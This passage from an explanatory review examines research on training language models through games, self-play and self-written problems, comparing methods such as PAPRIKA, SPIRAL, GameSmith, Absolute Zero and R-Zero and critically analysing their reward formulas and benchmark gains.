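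Two further tests used variations of tasks that were in the model's training or close to it. The model trained on all ten groups beat the starting model at Wordle with words of four or of six to ten letters, a much smaller change from its training than a new game. In a longer-running bandit test from earlier research, which measures the reward lost during play, a PAPRIKA model with no training on that task beat the starting model when there were few buttons, but its lead disappeared as the number of buttons grew. Tajwar and colleagues don't expect transfer to every new task and say it may sometimes be negative. They hope that more task groups would make transfer more reliable, but they did not test this.

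Ordinary benchmarks barely moved:

| Benchmark | Starting model | With PAPRIKA |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.88 | 8.14 |
| AlpacaEval (following requests) | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| MATH, hard problems | 24.6 | 25.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| IFEval (obeying exact instructions) | 84.4 | 85.4 |

Tajwar and colleagues ran these tests to check for damage and found no sign of any. They also found no evidence that practice at gathering information had made the model noticeably better at mathematics or science.

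### Choosing which tasks to practise

PAPRIKA's environments don't learn, so they get no harder as the agent improves, and PAPRIKA needs another way to find tasks worth practising. Trying every candidate first, as LILO does, would waste most of the budget in games where one attempt can take 20 turns. Tajwar and colleagues instead assume that similar tasks are similarly useful, so they can use a few tasks from a group to estimate how useful the rest are.

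They measure a task's learning potential by its coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the reward ÷ mean reward

The standard deviation is large when attempts have very different outcomes, and such attempts make good pairs. Dividing by the mean makes tasks with different reward scales comparable.

The paper doesn't work out what this rule does when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, but the calculation is short. The mean is then the success rate p and the variance is p(1 − p), so

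coefficient = √(p(1 − p)) ÷ p = √((1 − p) ÷ p)

The coefficient is 3 at p = 0.1, 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.33 at p = 0.9. The variance alone would treat p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 as equally useful, while the coefficient rates the harder task nine times as high. As p approaches zero, the coefficient grows without limit. Favoring harder tasks this way might be reasonable for PAPRIKA, which needs only one success in 20 attempts to make a pair. At p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 88%.

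The experiment, however, used the number of turns in place of the reward, with every failure counting as 20 turns. This changes the rule's preferences, because turns are a cost and a hard task now has a high mean. Suppose that every win takes 10 turns. The mean is then 20 − 10p and the standard deviation is 10√(p(1 − p)), which gives:

| Success rate | Coefficient with rewards of 1 and 0 | Coefficient with turn counts |
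|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

In this simplified case, the coefficient peaks at a success rate of two-thirds, so the rule favours fairly easy tasks. The peak is still above one half for any other fixed win length. Real wins vary in length, which further raises the coefficient of easy tasks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a rule that favours hard tasks.

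To choose a group, PAPRIKA uses a standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". It was designed for the same kind of problem as the agent's bandit task, with task groups here in place of buttons. Each group gets a score:

score = average coefficient so far + √(2 log N ÷ n)

N is the total number of tasks sampled and n is the number sampled from this group. The second term is large for groups that have rarely been sampled, so the algorithm keeps checking them. It then draws a random task from the group with the highest score, has the agent attempt it 20 times, and updates the average. All the attempts remain available for training.

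The second term matters a lot when there are only a few hundred tasks to choose. If three groups had coefficients of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, UCB would favour the first but still choose the others regularly, dividing 250 choices roughly as 141, 76 and 33.

Tajwar and colleagues tested the task-selection algorithm on twenty questions alone, with GPT-4o-mini sorting the secret topics into easy, medium and hard groups. In each of three rounds, the algorithm chose 250 tasks, and the model trained on the resulting games before the next round. Compared with choosing tasks uniformly at random, average success was 1.4 points higher after the third round, and pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, was 3.3 points higher. These differences are small, and with 367 test topics and three runs of each method, chance could easily produce a gap of about one point in average success and two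 in pass@4. The experiment also didn't test choosing among the ten games, where a good choice might matter more. Tajwar and colleagues add that the algorithm's performance depends heavily on the quality of the difficulty groups.

A later paper, *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025), also treats categories of problems as the arms of a bandit, but it chooses among them during reinforcement learning. Because a category's value changes as the model learns, the method replaces the plain average with one that gives recent results more weight.

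*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which Tajwar co-wrote, gives hard tasks more weight in the update. Its method, MaxRL, divides each advantage by the mean of the group's rewards, whereas GRPO divides by their standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and 0, a win's advantage is (1 − p) ÷ p and a loss's is −1. A single win in eight attempts therefore has an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. The root-mean-square size of these advantages is √((1 − p) ÷ p), which equals the coefficient that PAPRIKA's rule would give. On mathematics problems, MaxRL was up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO at turning extra attempts into correct answers when a perfect checker picked out the correct ones. This is stronger evidence for emphasizing hard tasks than the twenty-questions experiment, although it concerns how much to learn from a task rather than which task to attempt.

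### Online training on the same kinds of task

Tajwar and colleagues expected online reinforcement learning to work better than training on stored games. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) tried the online approach on twenty questions in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*. They trained Qwen3 agents with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and Qwen3-14B answered the agents' questions. The agents first learned to imitate 8,918 turns from games by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the training data were not all self-generated. After this step, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 13.3% of games on 433 unseen secrets. Online training using GRPO with a reward for the whole game raised this to 24.4%.

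A second version, which reached 33.7%, also rewarded individual questions. After each reply, it measured the probability b that the agent itself gave to the correct answer, and added a bonus to the reward for that turn:

bonus = 0.1 × max(0, log b after the reply − log b before it)

If the probability of "orca" rises from 0.1% to 1%, the bonus is 0.23. A question about sharks, asked when the agent already knows the animal is a mammal, should barely change that probability, so its bonus should be close to zero. PAPRIKA has no such signal, so if a wasted question appears in the better game of a pair, training encourages it along with the good ones. The bonus requires the correct answer during training, which is always available in a synthetic guessing game. It also needs careful scaling, because training collapsed when the scaling factor was 0.5 or more instead of 0.1.

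Auzina and colleagues tested the agents on three of PAPRIKA's task groups that the agents had not been trained on. The 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the bonus beat the one trained with ordinary GRPO by 12.6 points on guess my city, 28.5 on murder mystery and 11.1 on customer service. These gains are over another online method, not PAPRIKA, but they show that practice on a single game can carry over to several others.

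Lin and colleagues count three consecutive attempts at the same task as one game. The agent keeps its earlier attempts in context, and its reward is the number of successes. A failed attempt can therefore be worthwhile if it reveals, for example, the layout of a maze. They trained with GRPO on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested on two unseen tasks, mazes and Mastermind. A 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 on both. The method also did far better than standard reinforcement learning, so online training alone doesn't explain the result. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern with a related method, in which the agent also reflects on its earlier attempts. That method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated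 web shop.

It is less clear what the agents are getting better at. Tajwar and colleagues inferred from PAPRIKA's shorter games that the model was choosing better actions along the way. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested that inference for online training by comparing a model's actions before and after training in identical situations. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid-navigation game. Right after a mistake inserted by the experimenters, those figures were 67.3% and 65.7%.

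On this evidence, the trained agents had mainly learned to recover from errors. Recovering takes extra turns, and when Zhu and colleagues tightened the turn limit, the agents' advantage over the untrained model shrank and on some tasks reversed. PAPRIKA might not have this weakness, because its training pairs favour quick wins. But we can't tell from its average turn counts, because a model that recovers faster from bad questions would also finish sooner.

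## Do skills learned in games carry over to mathematics and other reasoning?

PAPRIKA's training left mathematics and science scores almost unchanged. SPIRAL raised them by about ten points in two models by training them only on TicTacToe, three-card poker and a trading game. The SPIRAL paper measures the change on eight benchmarks. Six cover mathematics and related problems: MATH-500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, the American competition AMC, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of the harder AIME. The other two are the science test GPQA-Diamond and the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

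### How far the scores rose

The table gives averages over the eight benchmarks. The imitation column is for models fine-tuned on Qwen3-32B's winning games.

| Model | Before | Imitating 25,000 games | SPIRAL | SPIRAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
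| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

SPIRAL has the best average for every model. The result for Qwen3-4B-Base held when Liu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. For Llama, imitation did better on two benchmarks, scoring 51.8 to SPIRAL's 49.8 on MATH-500 and 19.1 to 17.3 on OlympiadBench. Roughly doubling the number of games to imitate barely changed the averages.

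The gain depends heavily on the model. The three base models, which had no assistant training, gained 8 points or more, and the two that already had further training gained 2 or less. Liu and colleagues also report a gain of about two points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but the individual scores they list give an average gain of only one. A high starting score leaves less room to improve, which may explain DeepSeek's small gain. It can't explain Llama's, because Llama had the lowest starting average. Octothinker, a Llama model with extra training on mathematics, gained four times as much as the ordinary Llama. The difference would make sense if the games mainly help a model use mathematics it has already learned.

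Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 46.0, only 1.5 points higher than SPIRAL did. Following this with SPIRAL raised the score to about 48. These results also suggest that both kinds of training mostly improve how the model uses what it learned from text, since TicTacToe and three-card poker are unlikely to teach nearly as much mathematics as mathematics problems do.

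Liu and colleagues chose the three games to develop spatial, probabilistic and strategic skills, and they argue that these skills combine, but the evidence for this is weak. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised the average to 43.4, nearly the whole gain. Adding TicTacToe lowered the average to 41.3, and only the run with all three games did better than poker alone.

### Three habits and a model judge

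To explain the carryover, Liu and colleagues propose that games teach three habits of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. The first is going through the possible cases, as a poker player does when comparing a call with a fold. The second is calculating an expected value by weighting each outcome by its probability. The third, which they call pattern recognition, includes noticing that an opponent always bets with a king or that the sum of three consecutive integers is always a multiple of 3.

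To find these habits, they gave samples of the model's reasoning to GPT-4.1 and asked it to name whatever patterns kept recurring. GPT-4.1 then labelled 290 games of Kuhn Poker, mainly wins, and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. These came from before training, step 128 and step 400. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand. Late in training, the habits were this common:

| Habit | Games | Mathematics solutions |
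|---|---|---|
| Going through cases | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating an expected value | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising a pattern | 35% | 45% |

The average mathematics score rose from 31.2 to 39.6 as the habits became more common in the games. This does not show that the habits caused the improvement, because anything that changes steadily during training will rise or fall along with the score. For example, the games also grew much longer, but that is not a plausible cause of the better mathematics.

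The first row of the table shows only that the habit is about equally common in both domains, though Liu and colleagues describe it as near-perfect transfer. Mathematics problems often call for separate cases, so a model that has never played poker will go through cases too. They don't report a count for the model trained on ordinary mathematics problems, which would have been a useful comparison. They also assumed the conclusion when they told GPT-4.1 that patterns found in both domains "show transfer".

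The labels record whether a habit appears, even when the model uses it badly. In one of the paper's examples of expected value, the model must average A + BC + DEF over all the orderings of six numbers. It calculates the average of BC by multiplying the average of B by the average of C. This would be right if B and C were independent, but C can't take the number already assigned to B, so the answer is almost certainly wrong. In another example, the model at step 128 labels the parts of a three-part question "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3" and still gets it wrong.

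### Rewarding the habits directly

A better test of the explanation is to encourage this kind of reasoning during the games and see whether benchmark scores rise further. *Stratagem* comes close to such a test. Its researchers kept SPIRAL's three games and Qwen3-4B-Base, but had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of the games. They then changed the advantage to

new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

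The grade φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the reasoning would work outside the game. "King beats Queen" scores low, while listing the cases and calculating each one's expected payoff scores high. The grade ψ runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the reasoning deepens over the game, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions.

The formula rewards abstract reasoning less directly than it seems to, because φ makes the model learn more from games in which it reasoned abstractly, whether it won or lost. Suppose a win has a game advantage of +1 and a loss −1, and the reasoning in both games earns φ = 0.8. The φ term is then +0.8 for the win and −0.8 for the loss, and the two cancel out if the model wins half of its games. Only ψ rewards a way of reasoning regardless of the result. With ψ = 0.5, the advantages become +0.9 and −0.7.

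*Stratagem* also reports a rerun of SPIRAL for comparison. The average score across SPIRAL's eight benchmarks was 33.1 for the base model, 37.5 for the SPIRAL rerun, 40.8 with φ alone and 43.3 for the full method, which uses both grades. On HumanEval, a coding test, the base model scored 67.9, the SPIRAL rerun 77.4 and the full method 77.9.

These results suggest that the kind of reasoning a model practises in games affects what it gains elsewhere, but the evidence isn't strong. Liu and colleagues' own SPIRAL run averaged 44.5, higher than the full *Stratagem* method, so the comparison depends on a rerun that did much worse than the original. Some of the tests are also tiny. The score on AIME 2024 doubled from 10% to 20%, but that is three more correct answers out of 30. The weight of 0.2 on ψ is also the one that scored best on these benchmarks (0.1 averaged 41.7 and 0.3 averaged 38.9).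 GPT-4's judgement is also now part of the reward, so the model no longer learns only from who won.

### Learning how to give an answer

A more mundane explanation for the gains is that the games teach the model to format its answers correctly. Automatic graders look for a final answer in a set form, so a base model that solves a problem but formats the result differently may get no credit. SPIRAL's model writes its moves in the same "boxed" notation that mathematics benchmarks commonly require.

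The test setup can change a base model's score a lot. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4 for Liu and colleagues, 65.8 in *Stratagem* and 63.2 for Li and colleagues. This ten-point spread, before any further training, is about twice the 4.8 points that SPIRAL added on the same benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the older Qwen2.5 base models scored much lower when the questions were in the official chat template. Training that gets a model used to the template can therefore look like an improvement in mathematics.

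Presentation can't explain all of SPIRAL's gains. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, Liu and colleagues gave the base model worked examples, which should have taught it the expected form. The SPIRAL model got no examples and still scored 9.5 and 11.3 points higher. The runs against fixed opponents are stronger evidence that presentation isn't the whole explanation. Those models practised the same notation in the same poker game, yet their benchmark averages were slightly below the base model's in one case and well below it in the other.

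### Drawing out what Qwen already knows

A model's mathematics score can rise even when the rewards in training carry no information. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse. Even Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer problems of AIME 2025.

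Random rewards should not push a model in any particular direction, and researchers still disagree about why they helped. One proposal is that clipping updates reinforces whatever the model already tends to do, such as Qwen's habit of working through problems in a style like computer code. SPIRAL also clips updates, so the same could happen there. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's output is.

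Another proposed explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to training that activates memorised answers.

Earlier training affects the outcome of later training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo-2, one trained on about 3.9 trillion tokens and the other on 5 billion more. Both were then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed.

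This finding is awkward for SPIRAL, whose largest gains were on Qwen models. Liu and colleagues reply that training against a random player didn't help, and that training against Gemini helped less than self-play. But good moves still win more often against a random player, so the rewards from those games aren't random, and that training run collapsed anyway. They don't report a direct test, which would keep the self-play but decide the winner by tossing a coin.

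Two results count in SPIRAL's favour. Octothinker, which isn't a Qwen model, gained 8 points, and Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 6.2 to 13.3 on AIME 2025, the benchmark on which the gains from random rewards largely disappeared. But the AIME improvement amounts to about two problems out of 30.

### Games written by a model

GameSmith, by Li and colleagues, makes it possible to compare games with other training material and to separate the effects of self-play from those of imitating a stronger model. They had GPT-5 write new games within three templates based on SPIRAL's three games. The templates' fixed code handles tasks such as dealing cards, hiding what a player shouldn't see and awarding points, and GPT-5 supplies the rules. In one card game, for example, the winning hand is the one whose ranks add up closest to a target without going over. They admitted 26 of the 80 proposed games.

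A mistake in a game's code could reward the wrong player, so Li and colleagues tested their checks by planting faults in SPIRAL's games. The checks caught all 30 faulty versions. When the fault reversed the winner throughout a game, only one check caught it, by comparing the game with a second program that Qwen3-32B had written from the same description without seeing the original code.

Qwen3-32B first played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then improved through self-play. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained other copies of the smaller model to imitate Qwen3-32B on the same amount of text, taken either from SPIRAL's three games or from logic puzzles, spatial puzzles and competition mathematics. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks, six of which are short logic and tracking puzzles.

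| Model | Before | Imitation: non-game problems | Imitation: SPIRAL's games | Imitation: new games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating the teacher on the new games added 17.0 points, while imitating it on non-game problems added 15.3. Most of the gain therefore came from copying a stronger model's reasoning, regardless of whether the problems were games. The new games added 1.7 points more than the non-game problems for this model, and about three points more for Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM.

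Scores rose most on the skills the games use. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 28.5 points on logic puzzles and 18.9 on spatial and tracking puzzles, compared with 13.2 on mathematics and 6.7 on the two knowledge tests. Training on the new games still led to a higher mathematics score than training on the non-game problems, 45.7 to 40.6, although 43% of the non-game material was competition mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new card and trading games involve arithmetic. This reasonably explains the lead over SPIRAL's games, but is less convincing as an explanation for the lead over actual mathematics problems.

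The variety of games mattered more than the number of recorded games. With that number held constant, increasing the families of games from 4 to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. With all the families included, about 1,000 recorded games were enough to reach 62.3, and adding more made no real difference. Because so few examples were enough, the model is probably learning a general way of working through problems.

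Li and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of the answer format. When they deleted the teacher's reasoning from the training records and kept only the boxed moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8. But the model had learned to answer without any reasoning in 99.9% of cases, so the drop doesn't show that learning the format is useless. A fair test would teach the format while leaving the model's reasoning intact.

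### What self-play adds after imitation

The model had already learned the answer format from its teacher before self-play began, so the self-play stage is a cleaner test of what the model learns from the games themselves. Self-play added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base and less than a point for each of the other models. Li and colleagues reported the checkpoint they chose from several in each self-play run but tested the imitation-trained models only at the end, which slightly favours self-play. The improvement in Qwen3-4B-Base doesn't depend on that choice, because the model stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint.

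In SPIRAL, self-play without prior imitation training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 10.5 points. In another study that used SPIRAL's games, the same base model first learned by imitation, and self-play then added 1.9 points. The two studies used different benchmarks and lengths of training, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, imitation may also be able to teach the model much of what it learned from self-play in SPIRAL.

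Li and colleagues achieved these gains on the new games with CRAB, their replacement for SPIRAL's RAE. It combines the average result of other games in the batch with a prediction based on the variant's rules, its size and which player moves first:

baseline = (n × average of the other games + 4 × prediction) ÷ (n + 4)

advantage = result − baseline − 0.5 × value of the position

Here n is the number of other games in the batch with the same rules and role. The model plays each sampled variant five times, so n is usually 4, which gives equal weight to the average of the other games and the prediction. Late in training, Li and colleagues measured the baseline's average squared error as 0.240 with the average of the other games alone, 0.129 with the prediction alone and 0.096 with the two combined.

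The predicted value of a position runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on what the player can see. Suppose the other four games averaged +0.5. A predicted value of +0.1 then gives a baseline of 0.3, the average of the two. If the player loses, scoring −1, a move from a strong position valued at +0.8 has an advantage of about −1.7, while a move from a weak position valued at −0.8 has an advantage of about −0.9. Folding a bad poker hand is therefore penalized less for a lost match than under RAE.

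### The model that learned little from games

Training on SPIRAL's games slightly lowered Mistral-Nemo's average, whether by imitation or by self-play, which left it at 42.9. The new games helped, but non-game problems helped more than twice as much.

Mistral-Nemo's results were also very uneven. After imitation training on the new games, it improved by 10.8 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.1 on mathematics, and its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 32.2 to 20.1. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25, so many of its answers were probably missing or in the wrong form. The model could clearly learn from the teacher, since training on the non-game problems raised its average by 10.6 points, but it didn't apply much of the reasoning from the games to other problems. This can't be simply because it isn't a Qwen model, since GLM isn't one either and did well.

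### From games to teamwork

Games might also teach a model to work with others, which tests of a single model can't measure. *MARSHAL* uses self-play to train Qwen3-4B, which already reasons at length, on TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of the cooperative game Hanabi. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they share a reward for each card they play correctly.

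The training carried over to larger games of the same kinds, with improvements of 28.7% on the poker game Leduc Hold'em and 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi. As in SPIRAL, transfer depended on the opponent, and a model trained on Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert scored zero on all five of the other games.

The researchers then tested the models on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, both alone and in two multi-agent systems. In MAD, one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. In AutoGen, the agents work on the answer together.

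| Model | Alone | MAD (debate) | AutoGen (cooperation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before game training | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| MARSHAL, all three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

The SPIRAL model did best when each model worked alone. Nearly all of its three-point gain came from four more correct answers on AMC and a rise from 39.8 to 51.2 on AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The original model scored 80.7 on AQUA-RAT in the debate system, so its 39.8 when working alone probably reflects how it gave its answers more than its skill at algebra.

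MARSHAL's advantage appeared when agents worked together. In debates, its model answered 90 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, compared with 75 for the original model. In AutoGen, five more correct answers on AIME and AMC accounted for about 70% of the gain.

The researchers conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for teamwork. Their debate results fit this conclusion, because the models trained only on TicTacToe or poker did better than the one trained only on Hanabi. Their teamwork results in AutoGen fit it less well, because the poker and Hanabi models tied at 81.54.

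An analysis of the failed GPQA-Diamond debates gives more direct evidence that the model had learned to work with others. After training, failures such as ignoring another agent's input or drifting off task fell by 11.5%, compared with about 7% for problems such as bad formatting and repetition.

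## How can a model set itself problems of the right difficulty?

In self-play games, an equally strong opponent keeps the difficulty right and the rules decide who won. A model that writes its own training problems has neither, so it needs another way to find problems it can solve only some of the time, and to get reliable answers to them even though it often gets them wrong. Three systems from 2025 set the difficulty in much the same way, by rewarding a proposer according to how a solver does on its problems. They get the answers from different sources: Absolute Zero uses a Python interpreter, R-Zero takes a vote among the solver's own answers, and SPICE uses documents.

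### Problems made from programs

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both wrote and solved problems about short Python programs. Each problem starts from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. For example, a program that returns the second-largest number in a list would return 4 for the input [3, 9, 4].

In a deduction problem, the solver gets a program and an input and has to predict the output. In an abduction problem, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. Any input that works is correct, even if it differs from the original. In an induction problem, the solver gets a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write the program. The program must also give the right outputs for pairs the solver wasn't given, so it can't just list the outputs it was given.

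The proposer doesn't have to work out any of the answers. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input, and the interpreter computes the output. For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. The data gate admits a program if it runs without error, returns something, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output when run twice. Valid problems go into a store, and each prompt to the proposer includes a few of them with an instruction to write something different. The store began with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged.

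Running a program in an interpreter shows very reliably what it does, but some bad problems can still get through. Running a program twice won't catch every random one, because two runs of a coin-tossing program agree half the time. The checks also don't cover the descriptions in induction problems, so a description can mislead the solver even when all the outputs are right.

### A reward for hard problems

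The solver attempts each new problem several times. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

Under this formula, the proposer gets no reward for impossible or trivial problems, and the most reward for the hardest of the rest. A problem solved in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one solved in four gets 0.5. Zhao and colleagues write that problems of moderate difficulty get the most reward, which doesn't seem to match the formula.

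The two fit together better once we allow for luck. The proposer can't choose exactly how many attempts will succeed. If each of the eight succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The second term is the chance that all eight attempts fail, in which case the reward is 0 instead of 1. The average reward peaks at p = 0.26. At p = 0.01, it is only 0.07, because the solver usually fails every time. The proposer therefore does best by writing problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to about 6%, so the number of attempts affects the difficulty as much as the formula does.

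A proposal that fails the gate receives a reward of −1. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The model plays two roles for each of three kinds of problem, and Zhao and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each of the six combinations, much as SPIRAL does for its players.

### What the programs taught

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

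| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Coder model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. But that model, trained on 57,000 problems, started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. From the same starting point, Absolute Zero scored 46.8, compared with 48.6 for the model trained on human-selected problems. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.7 without any of this training. Part of the Coder model's lead therefore comes from starting with a model that was already good at code.

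Performance improved far more in mathematics than in coding, although all the training problems were about programs. As with SPIRAL, the gains were large for Qwen and small for Llama, so some of the improvement may come from the Qwen models learning to use and present knowledge they already had.

It is less clear how much the proposer's reward helped. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell by 3.0 points when they showed the proposer no earlier problems, and by 3.5 when they used only deduction problems. In this system, the variety of problems seems to have mattered more than rewarding the proposer for difficulty.

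### Answers by vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of the same model in alternating stages, one as the proposer of mathematics problems and the other as the solver. The prompt asks the proposer for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. An interpreter can't check the answer to an ordinary mathematics problem written in words, so *R-Zero* uses the solver's most common answer as the label.

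The solver answers each question ten times. If a is the share of its answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

reward = 1 − 2|a − 0.5|

minus a penalty if the batch contains many similarly worded questions. After five updates, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The data gate keeps those for which between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one, and the solver trains on them with GRPO for 15 updates. It earns 1 whenever it gives the answer that won the vote.

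The share a measures agreement among the solver's answers, which can be very different from its success rate. Suppose five answers are 14, three are 12 and two are something else. Then a is 0.5, and the proposer gets the full reward. If the correct answer is 12, the success rate is 30%, and training will push the solver towards 14. If all ten answers are the same wrong answer, the gate drops the question as too easy. And a can never be zero, because even if all ten answers differ, the one chosen as the most common matches itself. A question with no discoverable answer, like the one about the flipped coin, can also earn the proposer the full reward.

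Voting can still produce labels that are right more often than the model's individual answers. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from the first round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The starting model got 48% of the questions right, but 79% of the labels chosen by vote were right. Wrong answers tend to differ from each other, so the correct one can win a vote without having a majority.

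A majority vote is usually wrong when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one. Suppose the solver always gives one of two answers, and we take a vote over nine independent attempts. The vote will be right 73% of the time if the solver is right 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time if the solver is right 40% of the time. In the second case, training on the result will make the mistake more common.

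The proposer did learn to write harder questions. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. Over the same rounds, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63%. A separate check with Gemini as the judge found a fall from 71% to 49%, so between about a third and a half of the labels were wrong by then. (Performance later declined as well, though Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the main cause.)

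Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1, and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 49.2 to 54.7. Two OctoThinker models gained between two and three points. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on labelled mathematics problems instead gave a score less than a point higher than R-Zero's.

Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from an untrained proposer. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.4 this way, compared with 48.1 after one round of R-Zero, so most of its early gain came from training the proposer, unlike in Absolute Zero. For the OctoThinker models, however, training the proposer added less than a point in the first round.

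### When the proposer knows no more than the solver

If a proposer has no information that the solver lacks, the solver will probably also get right any question the proposer can answer confidently, and so learn nothing from it. On questions the solver often gets wrong, the proposer's own answers are probably unreliable too.

Some problems avoid this because they are easier to make than to solve. For example, multiplying two large primes is easier than factoring the result. Absolute Zero's abduction problems are similar, because running a program is easier than finding an input that produces a given output. The interpreter runs the program, which adds information that neither role had, but only about programs.

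R-Zero adds no outside information. Its prompt asks the proposer to give an answer to each problem, but the label comes from a vote among the solver's answers. Even when the proposer builds a problem backwards from a known answer, the label therefore depends on the solver. The vote can make the model more consistent, but it can't correct an error that most of the solver's answers share.

R-Zero performed worse when a single model both wrote and answered the questions. In the first round, 63.4% of the labels were correct, compared with 71.0% for two separate models, and the average mathematics score began to fall after one round instead of three. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

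### Hiding the document

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also used a single model for both roles, but the proposer gets a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, half mathematical and half general, and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver sees only the question. Because the proposer has the passage, it can supply an answer that the model couldn't have produced from memory.

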